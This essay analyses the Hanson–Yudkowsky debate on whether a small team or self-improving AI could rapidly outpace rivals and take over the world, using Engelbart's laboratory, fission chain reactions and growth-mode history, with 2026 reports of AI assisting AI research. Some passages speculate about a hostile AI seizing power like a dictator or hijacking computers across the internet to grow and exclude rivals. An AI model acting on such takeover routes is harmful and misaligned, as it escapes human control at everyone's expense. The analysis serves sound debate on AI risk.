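# Robin Hanson's "Friendly Teams": can a small team build a friendly AI that takes over the world?

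## Hanson's argument and the case of Douglas Engelbart

*Friendly Teams* is a short essay that the American economist Robin Hanson published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 15 November 2008. Hanson asks why anyone should expect a small team of artificial intelligences to improve itself rapidly and take over the world. He compares such a team to the one led by Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory invented the computer mouse. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for people who work with documents and ideas, and he had a skilled staff build tools that would help them build better tools. The team displaced almost nothing despite its long head start.

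Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia. His main opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote for the same blog and worked on the theory of advanced AI at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson led up to the essay with two posts, "Fund UberTool?" on 12 November and "Engelbart as UberTool?" on 13 November. Over the following weeks, he and Yudkowsky traded dozens more on whether one AI could suddenly outpace everyone else. MIRI collected the exchange in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which opens with these three posts.

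"Foom" is a very fast rise in one AI's ability through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to a mind or system makes it better at finding the next. How far this goes depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average size of the further improvement that one improvement sets off, relative to the first. If k is 0.5, a gain of one unit leads to another half unit, then a quarter, and so on, and the total approaches two units. If k is 0.9, the total approaches ten. If k is 1 or more, the process sustains itself.

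Yudkowsky's term "friendly AI" means an AI whose final goals and behaviour are good for people, however powerful it is. A team or an AI that got far enough ahead might set up a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Information leaks, meaning any routes by which competitors learn of a leader's advances and copy them, can hold the leader back.

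### The UberTool plan

Hanson starts from the fact that people use tools to make tools. He says tool type A "aids" tool type B if people use A when they improve B. Aid can be circular, as when a better lathe cuts better screws, which make a more accurate lathe. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Such changes separate what he calls growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate, such as hunting, farming or industry.

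He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist judging a business plan. UberTool Corp has chosen a set of tools that aid one another and plans to spend millions pushing them through such a storm. Its staff will improve the tools, then repeatedly use the improved versions to improve them further. The company may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main advances to itself and focus on whatever makes its own tool developers more productive. It will emerge only when its costs are so low that it could "enter and dominate most industries". At this stage, "take over the world" means only taking over markets.

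The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify an investment, so Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the chance was even that high. Yudkowsky answered, in a comment included in their ebook, that the company would need something on the order of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming set the bar too low. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in the plan would not behave that way.

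### Engelbart's laboratory

Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart came closest to trying it. Engelbart told his own story in a retrospective that appeared with *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*. Irby had spent seven years in Engelbart's laboratory. In 1951, as a young electrical engineer, Engelbart decided that humanity's problems were growing faster than its ability to cope with them, and that the most useful thing to do was improve that ability. He pictured himself working at a large screen like the radar consoles he had serviced in the Navy. In 1957 he joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, and from 1959 a small Air Force grant paid for part of his time.

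The result was a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. Engelbart proposed to start with computer programmers, because the researchers were programmers themselves and would be the first to gain. A group of four to six people would try to get better at their own job and would immediately use everything they produced in that work. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, describe this method, which Engelbart called bootstrapping, as building a tool, testing it while still inventing it, and refining it. Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart’s “Augmenting Human Intellect”*, quotes a passage in which Engelbart hoped that research could "greatly accelerate" the slow spread of new equipment to the outside world. In his plan, ambitious people would see methods that worked and create a market for the machines.

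Engelbart struggled to get funding. One agency turned him down because it thought Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computing expertise for him to find staff. Then the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took over the computing office of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and agreed to fund the project in early 1963. The first year went badly, and Engelbart credited an unexpected offer from Robert Taylor, then at NASA, with saving the programme. Equipment took up much of the budget. The only suitable small computer the team knew of had 8K of memory and cost well over $100,000 in 1963 dollars.

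By 1968 the group had a working system, NLS (for "online system"), in which a dozen workstations shared one computer. In *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart and English (1968) described the staff's task as "recursive" because they were developing tools and techniques to make themselves more effective at that same task. On 9 December 1968 they showed the system for 90 minutes to an audience of more than a thousand at a conference in San Francisco. They demonstrated the mouse, linked documents, and two people about 30 miles apart working on the same text while seeing each other's faces. Engelbart expected the world to start augmenting itself the next day, but he recalled that "it didn't happen" and that the group "went ahead anyway."

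Engelbart's team was small, though sources differ on its size. In the retrospective that Irby introduced, Engelbart put the staff at about 18 in 1969 and 45 in 1976. Bardini and Friedewald give about 30 for 1969, and the Computer History Museum gives a peak of 50.

The decline began while the staff was still growing. In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run the information centre of the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet. He hoped to turn the network's users into users of NLS, but most of them wanted a library, and many found NLS hard to learn and slow over the early connections. Meanwhile Xerox opened a well-funded research centre nearby, called PARC. So many people left for it that some joked bitterly that Engelbart's laboratory was a training programme for PARC. Those who left in 1970 and 1971 included several of the people who had built NLS, among them Bill English,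 the engineer who had made the mouse work.

In 1972 Engelbart divided the remaining staff into four groups and required them to meet for at least two hours a week to discuss the organisation and themselves. The meetings brought out widespread complaints about unclear goals and his leadership. Some of the staff turned to a commercial self-help seminar, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald date the end of ARPA's funding to 1974. In 1977 SRI sold the project to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

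### Where Hanson's account holds up

Hanson's brief summary is broadly right, but some details are inaccurate. He credits the 1968 demonstration with introducing email, but the team did not specify its first mail system until afterwards. He also writes that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that the team dispersed. Engelbart, however, remembered significant support from ARPA and the Air Force until 1977, though from 1974 more of it went to projects that other organisations had defined, and his own programme "virtually stopped". Whichever date is right, some of the most important builders left before he lost the funding.

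More of the argument rests on Hanson's remark that the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He offers no measurement to support this. Engelbart remembered that his programmers had moved NLS to a new computer in remarkably short time, and he gave NLS part of the credit. But in November 1973, when the group had been bootstrapping for ten years, a staff member named Donald Wallace wrote in an internal memo that a breakthrough in programming was "necessary and maybe long overdue". He would hardly have written that if the tools had been making the group better and better at improving them, so Hanson's impression is probably correct.

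It is harder to say why this happened. Hanson doubts that a few missing insights were the cause. He writes that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of builders and users.

Much of the history fits this. In 1973 Richard Watson, one of Engelbart's managers, complained that NLS was "not finished through to the level of detail necessary" for many of the information centre's needs. Engelbart also wanted users to type with one hand by pressing chords on a five-key handset while the other hand held the mouse, and he reported that his six-year-old children had learned the code in less than a week. The public adopted the mouse but not the handset. A team that tested its designs mainly on itself was unlikely to discover that the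 public wouldn't want the handset, although Sitaker's explanation is that Engelbart clung to an early design.

The later history of Engelbart's ideas also fits Hanson's argument. In a chapter of Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham (2019), *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, the political scientist Glenn Fong traces them through PARC's Alto computer of 1973, which had overlapping windows and on-screen folders. Xerox built nearly two thousand Altos at over $16,000 each, but they were never a commercial success. Apple's Steve Jobs saw the machine in 1979, the Macintosh came out in 1984, and Microsoft had no fully working graphical interface before 1990. Sitaker estimates that Engelbart's innovations took 20 years to begin reaching office workers and 40 to reach society at large.

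There are other possible explanations, though, and one is the price of hardware. Engelbart deliberately worked on displays that almost nobody could afford, expecting them to be cheaper by the time people had learned to use them well. Visiting the future would not have given him cheap chips, and neither would a larger community of users, at least not directly. Another explanation is a change in the sponsors' priorities. Licklider (1975) warned colleagues in an Easter message that ARPA's leadership was devaluing basic research in favour of applied work on the military's pressing problems. He was describing the agency as a whole, but a laboratory can lose its funding in such a climate regardless of how well its tools work. Bardini and Friedewald themselves attribute the failure to both internal collapse and outside indifference. Hanson presents his "thousands of small insights" as nearly the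 whole explanation, when they are plausibly one part of it.

### The argument and its logic

Laid out in steps, the argument of *Friendly Teams* goes like this:

1. Engelbart's laboratory was close to an ideal case for the UberTool plan. It had a powerful new technology, tools that were unusually good at improving one another, detailed foresight and a skilled team.
2. The team displaced almost nothing, and its tools did not make it radically productive even at improving those tools.
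3. A few missing insights do not explain this. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.
4. Small teams have sometimes gained sudden and disproportionate power, but Hanson cannot recall a case in which the power came from rapidly and mutually improving tools.
5. Some people fear that a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, will improve itself rapidly and take over the world. What makes that more reasonable than UberTool?

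Hanson intends the last step as a real question. The other four steps do not show that an AI could not do what Engelbart's staff failed to do. They put the burden of proof on anyone who expects an AI to succeed, who must say how the two cases differ and why the difference matters. Yudkowsky first replied under the post by asking what distinguished Engelbart from the two occasions on which a takeover of the world had succeeded, adding that he did not mean farming or industry. Hanson referred him to an earlier post on what makes such transitions more or less equal. Yudkowsky later argued that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds of the people making them.

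One failed laboratory should change people's minds less than the story suggests. Suppose an optimist thinks that a team as well placed as Engelbart's takes off half the time, while a sceptic thinks it happens once in a thousand tries. The optimist gave failure a 50% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%, so the failure shifts the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of about two. If the optimist had expected success only one time in ten, the shift would be about 11%. Engelbart's case is evidence against being confident that tools would take off. It should barely change the minds of people who think a takeover is unlikely but worry about it because even a small chance of losing control of the world is serious.

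Hanson's argument therefore depends mostly on the general claims that good tools need many people to develop them and that history has no example of an UberTool. If the first claim is true of tools in general, Engelbart only illustrates it. The claim may fail for AI, however, if a machine can generate and test the thousands of small insights by itself. Hanson allows for this exception by writing "most tools" and "usually".

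Engelbart was also an odd stand-in for UberTool. The company in the thought experiment keeps its gains in-house until it is ready to emerge suddenly. Engelbart demonstrated his system to a thousand competitors and colleagues, and he and English wrote that they hoped to transfer it, whole or in pieces, to help others. Hanson rightly acknowledges that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. The case therefore provides very little evidence about whether a secretive team could keep a lead.

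Engelbart's case is a better test of whether tools that improve tools will compound. Openness does not explain a lack of compounding, because a laboratory that gives away its inventions can still use them. If NLS had doubled the staff's productivity every year or two, the gains would have been visible within the laboratory, regardless of what Xerox copied. And if Hanson is right that Engelbart needed the small insights of a large community, secrecy would have made things worse by cutting him off from it.

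Some readers who reread these posts in 2012 looked for counterexamples to the claim that no small team had gained sudden power in this way. One pointed to August 1945, when the United States twice used a decisive new weapon, the atomic bomb, but the United States is not a small team. Another noted that many individuals have seized whole governments, typically a general staging a coup or an elected leader who legislates himself unlimited power, and argued that a hostile AI would look much more like a dictator than like a firm. But a general needs an army that obeys him, or at least does not resist, so coups depend on the cooperation of many people.

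Neither example really contradicts Hanson. He allowed that small teams had sometimes become powerful very quickly, and denied only that mutually improving tools had been the cause. A coup involves no such tools, and the bomb came from an enormous state programme, not from a closed set of tools that got better at making each other. But the examples do show that a takeover need not follow the UberTool route. An AI that could command obedience or get hold of a decisive weapon would not have to undercut every industry on price, and the failure of Engelbart's laboratory is not evidence about the danger from such an AI.

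A third reader in the same discussion tried to explain why UberTool sounds so implausible. A firm can put its profits into growing or into becoming more productive. Finding a productivity trick costs a small firm about as much as a large one, but the large firm can apply it to many more workers, so a small firm that spends everything on productivity, as UberTool does, gets poor value for its money. The reader thought an AI might escape this problem because it could grow at the same time, by taking over computers across the internet, and because its work would not have to go through humans.

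## Whether better tools keep producing better tools

Yudkowsky's main reply to Hanson was that a tool can be very useful without helping anyone much to invent the next tool, and that progress can feed on itself only if tools do help with inventing more tools. He argued this in three posts between 24 and 26 November 2008, and he took his model of the process from nuclear physics.

### The Chicago reactor

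In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and others split more uranium atoms. The average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another is called k. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers.

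On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, the team drew out the last control rod in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and told the others that this time the count would keep climbing, and it did. With k now at 1.0006, the intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times. If k had been 0.9994, each neutron fed into the pile would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in all before the chain died out.

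Improvements to tools add up in the same way. If the first gain is g and each later gain is k times the one before, the total is T = g + gk + gk² + …. Everything after the first term is k times the whole sum, so T = g + kT, which gives T = g/(1−k) as long as k is constant and below 1.

Yudkowsky's example of a low k is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and makes it run faster. Running such a compiler on its own code makes it work faster, but it still makes the same changes to any program, so a second pass gains nothing and k is zero. He also considered a more favourable case, a compiler that always runs out of time before it has tried every possible speed-up. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can search further on the next pass, which brings the total gain to 24%. The third pass brings it to 24.8%, and the gain never exceeds 25%, which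 is g/(1−k) with g at 20% and k at 0.2. Even this limited gain assumes, unrealistically, that more searching always produces speed-ups at the same rate.

### Where the comparison is loose

Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. Fissions are all much alike, but a self-improving AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to keep finding new improvements, so it would advance unevenly, and k would describe only its average progress over many of them.

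There is also no reason to expect k to stay constant. In one of Yudkowsky's own illustrations, a 50% gain in productivity leads to a further 10% and then to 1%, so k falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A falling k can stop the process even if k starts well above 1. If k is 1.5 in the first round and drops by 0.3 each time, the gains grow for two rounds, then shrink, and add up to about seven times the first gain. But k could also rise, because an AI that improves itself changes its own ability to find improvements, whereas the neutrons in a reactor don't rebuild the pile.

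The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes, which k doesn't measure. When k is 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. The Chicago pile completed them in two minutes because each took about a tenth of a second. If a round of AI improvement took six months, doubling at the same k would take almost 600 years. A foom therefore needs either a k well above 1 or very short rounds.

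Some readers doubted that the story helped Yudkowsky's case. In the comments under *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one argued that Hanson was closer to Fermi's position, since he had a model and drew a prediction from it, while Yudkowsky mostly warned that models can fail. Others replied that Hanson's model was far less precise than Fermi's and was only a rough line through a few historical events. Both complaints seem fair. The story shows that a smooth build-up can change character when it crosses a threshold, but Fermi could calculate where his threshold was, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could do that for AI. The story appears again in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

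### Why Engelbart's tools did not compound

In the third post, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky used this reasoning to explain what went wrong in Engelbart's laboratory. People notice only a small part of the work their minds do. A writer is aware of typing and retyping, but not of the mental processes that produce a good sentence or a good argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing went into typing and retyping, he would expect cut-and-paste editing to make people 20% more productive when the real gain would be 2%.

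The error matters more when the work is inventing better tools, because so much of that work goes unseen. If gains feed back as they do in the compiler example, with k equal to the first gain, Engelbart would expect a 20% gain to grow to 25%, but he would actually get a 2% gain that grows to 2.04%.

Yudkowsky added that Engelbart had designed for users like himself, who were rare. No software has yet turned an average person into an Engelbart. Putting more people on a problem doesn't make up for this either. At Microsoft, 43 people had a say in the shutdown menu of Windows Vista. They debated it for more than a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

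The percentages are illustrations, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. Still, his explanation fits Donald Wallace's 1973 complaint that a breakthrough in programming was perhaps overdue. It is also closer to Hanson's explanation than the two men's tone suggests. Both thought that human minds, rather than equipment, limited progress, but Hanson concluded that making good tools takes a great many minds, while Yudkowsky thought it takes a better one.

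To show what a better mind would change, Yudkowsky imagined a computer mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click. Unlike an ordinary mouse, which leaves its inventor no smarter, this one would improve the mind that produces all the other improvements, including the design of the next mouse.

Direct access to its own thinking is not enough to make a system take off, and Yudkowsky's example was Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. Eurisko worked by rules of thumb and could apply those rules to one another. For instance, it went from the rule "investigate extreme cases" to investigating cases close to the extremes. Most of the conceptual effort went into writing the rules in a form that Eurisko could change without breaking them. The program helped to design computer chips, and it became champion of a space-war game called Traveller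 without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought its self-improvement loop was more closed than anything before it. But its changes to itself set off too few further changes, and it stalled even though Lenat stepped in to prune its rules.

Yudkowsky attributed Eurisko's failure to a lack of insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of the failure and had based his next project, Cyc, on it. Cyc was a hand-built store of everyday knowledge, and Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. He also suspected that only a few insights have a wide scope. Eurisko is awkward for a simple version of Yudkowsky's argument whoever is right about the cause. It could rewrite its own rules and its k was still below 1, so self-modification alone cannot explain the difference between an AI that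 takes off and Engelbart's laboratory. The system's ability to find the next improvement matters at least as much.

### Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky had said that a computer gives its user perhaps a 10% advantage. Hanson asked whether he really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with 1950 tools, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the gain in intelligence, and that only the part of a gain that goes back into making better tools counts. He said some programmers still swore by Emacs, a 1970s text editor used mainly from the keyboard, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

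That answer works for the mouse but is weak for computers, because engineers use computers to design chips that nobody could lay out by hand, and programmers use programming languages to write better languages. Yudkowsky conceded the next day that some of these uses come close to being a repeatable cycle, but he did not think the effect was strong enough to push k above 1. He may well have been right, since a large k would have shown up as runaway growth in the computer industry, but he offered no measurement.

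Hanson's second objection was about the word "recursive", which Yudkowsky reserved for changes to the architecture of the mind. Hanson asked why, since many innovations let people deliberately control something they previously had to accept as it was, and each one gives them more ways to improve everything else. He noted that such innovations could in principle raise the growth rate, but that changes in the rate have been very rare.

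Yudkowsky answered most fully on 1 December. He argued that farming and science changed what people knew but left the brain processes they learned with roughly the same. An AI that finds a better way to store memories can adopt it and then work on the next problem with a better mind. He thought this loop should either fizzle out or explode, because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce steady progress at a human pace. As evidence that returns need not diminish quickly, he noted that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.

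Hanson replied that one can describe almost any novelty either as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, and that what matters is which description predicts better. A reader raised the more specific problem that returns often shrink when researchers keep working in one field, and gave the example of computer chips, where steady progress has required exponentially growing investment. The evidence from brains shows that evolution found large gains up to the human level, but it doesn't show how hard the next gains are for a mind that has to find them by research.

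Hanson's third objection was to Yudkowsky's claim that economists treat new discoveries as coming from outside their models. Hanson and another commenter pointed Yudkowsky to a large literature on endogenous growth, in which economists try to explain innovation from within the economy. One reader objected that these models give no number anyone could apply to an AI improving its own intelligence. Hanson answered that they were at least as disciplined as Yudkowsky's theories, and the reader conceded this. Hanson also recommended Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper on how new ideas come from combining old ones, and Yudkowsky then retracted his claim about economists.

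Yudkowsky later adopted the economists' approach in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he says the key issue is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional ability a mind gets by using its ability to improve itself. In economic terms, this is k.

### AI systems that help to build AI

For most of the period since 2008, AI advanced through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, and did little of the research itself. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that year, he said he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest argument against Hanson, and had overlooked the duller possibility that people could make progress by using 10,000 specialised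 chips on a problem.

Yudkowsky replied that his original argument still held, because he had only claimed that self-improvement would carry an AI much further once it was capable. His 2008 posts support this, since they describe human programmers improving the young AI until it can take over. Ngo answered that anyone who had known in 2008 that such a surprise was coming should have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding advanced AI. Ngo's point seems right. It also means that fast progress in AI is not by itself a sign of a high k, because much of that progress came from bigger computers.

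AI now takes part in AI research, so we can look for the loop directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests of ability cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published a good deal of such evidence. The Decoder reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into production. Claude's share was above 90% in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a securities filing cited in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

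*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, September 2026) gives a figure closer to research itself. The figure deserves some caution because it is Anthropic's own and depends on what counts as leading a piece of research.

The code figures overstate how fast the loop is running. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be otherwise. The headline of TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) treats 45 times the code as 45 times the productivity.

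The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that as Claude wrote more code, the engineers who had to review it became the bottleneck, which explains the gap. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that did not speed up limit the overall pace. If writing code takes half of all research time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job takes 56% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. At 45 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.96, and it stays below 2 however fast coding becomes. The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky's typewriter example, in which the tool helped only with the visible part of the work.

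k is the size of one gain in research speed relative to the gain before it, so even an accurate figure for a single gain is not enough to calculate k. Suppose a new model makes a laboratory's research 50% faster. If the extra research leads to a successor that adds another 25%, k is 0.5, and if the successor adds 60%, k is 1.2. To measure k, someone would have to work out how much of the successor's improvement the extra research produced and how much the laboratory would have got anyway from more chips and staff.

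*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". But it also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Kavukcuoglu meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying the loop runs on its own. The faster release schedule is also weak evidence, because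 the four Gemini 4 models Google released in five weeks were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not four generations that each built the next. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment of this question, although things may have changed since.

So far, AI has taken over a substantial share of the work at one leading laboratory, Anthropic, and progress has neither stalled nor exploded. Yudkowsky thought this middle course unlikely. It isn't a clean test of his view, because he was describing a loop that no longer needs people, and people still review the code and supervise the research. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it is close to a threshold of drastically faster progress.

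Once people were no longer needed in the research, the pace of progress would depend on the returns to software research. If AI did all the research using a fixed stock of chips, research would speed up in proportion to the software's efficiency. Let r be the number of times that efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1, every doubling in efficiency takes as long as the one before. If r is 2, each takes about 30% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until something outside the software stops it. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing down. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is 1, as it is for k.

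i-SCOOP, in an account of Google DeepMind's thinking about the road to superintelligence, treats the shape of this curve as an open question. Growth could run away, or it could taper off once experiments, chip factories or money fail to keep pace. Even fully automated researchers would have to run experiments and wait for the results, which limits how short each round of improvement can be.

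## Whether one team can stay ahead of everyone else

A team whose tools keep improving can't take over the world if its competitors copy every advance. In a comment under *Friendly Teams*, Yudkowsky describes two successful takeovers, one by the first molecule that copied itself and the other by the human brain. Each got so far ahead that no rival caught up.

### The replicator and the brain

In *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky writes that for the first nine billion years of the universe, nothing built on earlier success. A star that burned unusually long did not pass its advantage on to the next star. Then a molecule formed that copied itself. If the chance of finding that molecule in any one place had been one in 10³⁰, ten billion copies would raise it to one in 10²⁰. Yudkowsky thought the errors in the copies mattered far more than their number. Some faulty copies were better at copying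 themselves, and their errors led to better ones still. This began a search that built on earlier successes. No other search was under way, and everything now alive descends from that molecule.

He told the story of the brain as an imaginary debate, set when early humans had just begun to talk. A sceptic argues that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genes, so chimpanzees should be able to do 95% of what humans can do. The sceptic also says that even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, humans would still gain by trading with them. The reply is that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything the chimpanzee could give back is worth.

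Hanson accepted both stories but drew a different lesson from the second. Useful genes can rarely cross between species, so a better brain could spread only if its owners multiplied and displaced others. But people can pick up ideas from each other through imitation and conversation, which has limited how much the first people with a new idea could gain. He asked what barrier would stop the next big innovation from spreading the same way.

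Yudkowsky answered that people could not install an AI's improved thinking methods in their own heads. That is a good reason to expect AIs to outpace people, but Hanson had also asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the other AIs. Yudkowsky replied a few days later that he expected AIs to differ so much in design that they would find it hard to use one another's improvements. He added that if they could trade improvements, they might advance together and still leave humanity behind.

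Later writers have questioned whether the brain is a useful precedent. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans gained symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations, both of which chimpanzees lack, and that this step from nothing to something can happen only once. Ngo thought that a sharp change in culture had caused part of the human rise, and that nothing like it would happen when people train AIs. Yudkowsky replied that AIs have advantages humans lacked, since a developer can probably just run more and more of an AI, while nobody can join brains together to make a bigger one. Any developer with enough computers has this advantage, though, so it favours the richest team, which may not be the first.

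### Hanson's growth modes

In *Outside View of Singularity*, from June 2008, Hanson counts perhaps four precedents when growth suddenly sped up: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, then of humans, farming and industry. The doubling times below come from his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. The last column assumes a human generation of 25 years.

| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Generations per doubling |
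|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | 10,000 |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 36 |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 0.6 |

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster again with industry. Hanson expected another jump of similar size, probably within a century, after which the economy would double every one to four weeks or so. These numbers are rough. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, and in *Flexible Law Wins* Hanson puts both earlier jumps at more than 150-fold. He concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the animal, hunting and early farming eras are poor.

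Hanson thought that early adopters had gained less from each successive jump, which matters for whether one team could take over. He suggested three causes. First, each doubling took fewer generations. If a leader keeps its advantage for a tenth of a doubling time, early humans had 1,000 generations to displace their rivals, early farmers had fewer than four, and the first industrialists had less than one. Second, people got better at sharing information. Third, economies came to depend on one another. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole pulled well ahead of outsiders.

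Hanson noted that the argument from generations depends on how long a generation lasts, and for AI it could easily support the opposite conclusion. If the economy doubles every month and a firm can copy a program in an hour, about 720 generations fit into a single doubling. He thought the other two trends were more robust, but a reader objected that AI also breaks the trend towards sharing. Rivals could usually work out how a new farming or industrial method worked, whereas a firm can keep an AI's code on its own servers.

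### Are these events comparable?

Yudkowsky objected to the list itself. In *The Weak Inside View*, he argued that past statistics are a good guide only when the new case has the same kinds of causes as the old ones. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the computing power of chips, which held for decades while human engineers designed them. If minds that thought a million times faster took over the work, he would expect chips to improve faster, though he could not say by how much.

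Hanson replied that every comparison ignores some details, and the skill is in ignoring the right ones. Someone deciding whether to hold up a hammer in a thunderstorm needs to know that the hammer is long and conducts electricity, but not what it cost. For analyzing a system that grows by accumulating knowledge, he preferred concepts that thousands of economists had tested over decades to ones Yudkowsky had worked out alone. Yudkowsky answered that using the one word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming the conclusion.

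Yudkowsky made the better argument about the list. Hanson picked his cases because growth sped up in them, and a speed-up doesn't determine how unevenly people share the gains. Four cases are also very few to infer a trend from. Hanson's argument is stronger when it turns to leaks and interdependence, because these are causes, and we can ask directly whether they would operate among AI developers.

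Hanson's probabilities suggest that most of his confidence didn't come from the trend either. He gave a 25% to 50% chance that the next transition would break the historical pattern. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Together, Hanson's two figures imply that he thought such an event was less than 4% likely even if the pattern did break.

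### What widens or narrows a lead

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson imagines several firms competing to develop the next lawnmower or mobile phone and asks what determines how far the best one beats the rest. The gap widens when firms start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when the first to arrive can easily seize and defend something valuable. It also widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices. If good tools depend on thousands of small insights, as Hanson believed, no single idea puts any firm far ahead.

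Leaks narrow the gap between the leader and its competitors, especially when they share technical standards and can easily use what they learn. Trade between competitors also narrows it, because a winner's suppliers gain along with the winner. The gap may also shrink because firms own shares in their rivals, governments break up a company that wins too much, or different products suit different customers. Adding competitors reduces the best firm's lead over the second best but increases its lead over the average.

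Yudkowsky agreed with all of this and added other factors. Competitors with very different designs will differ more in their results. Scientists who expect modest rewards will share more than competitors racing for one enormous prize, which is partly why Engelbart was willing to give away the mouse. An AI that took over poorly defended computers across the internet could also keep other AIs off them. Yudkowsky focused most on how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He thought this explained much of why brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their own wins any more than human toolmakers do.

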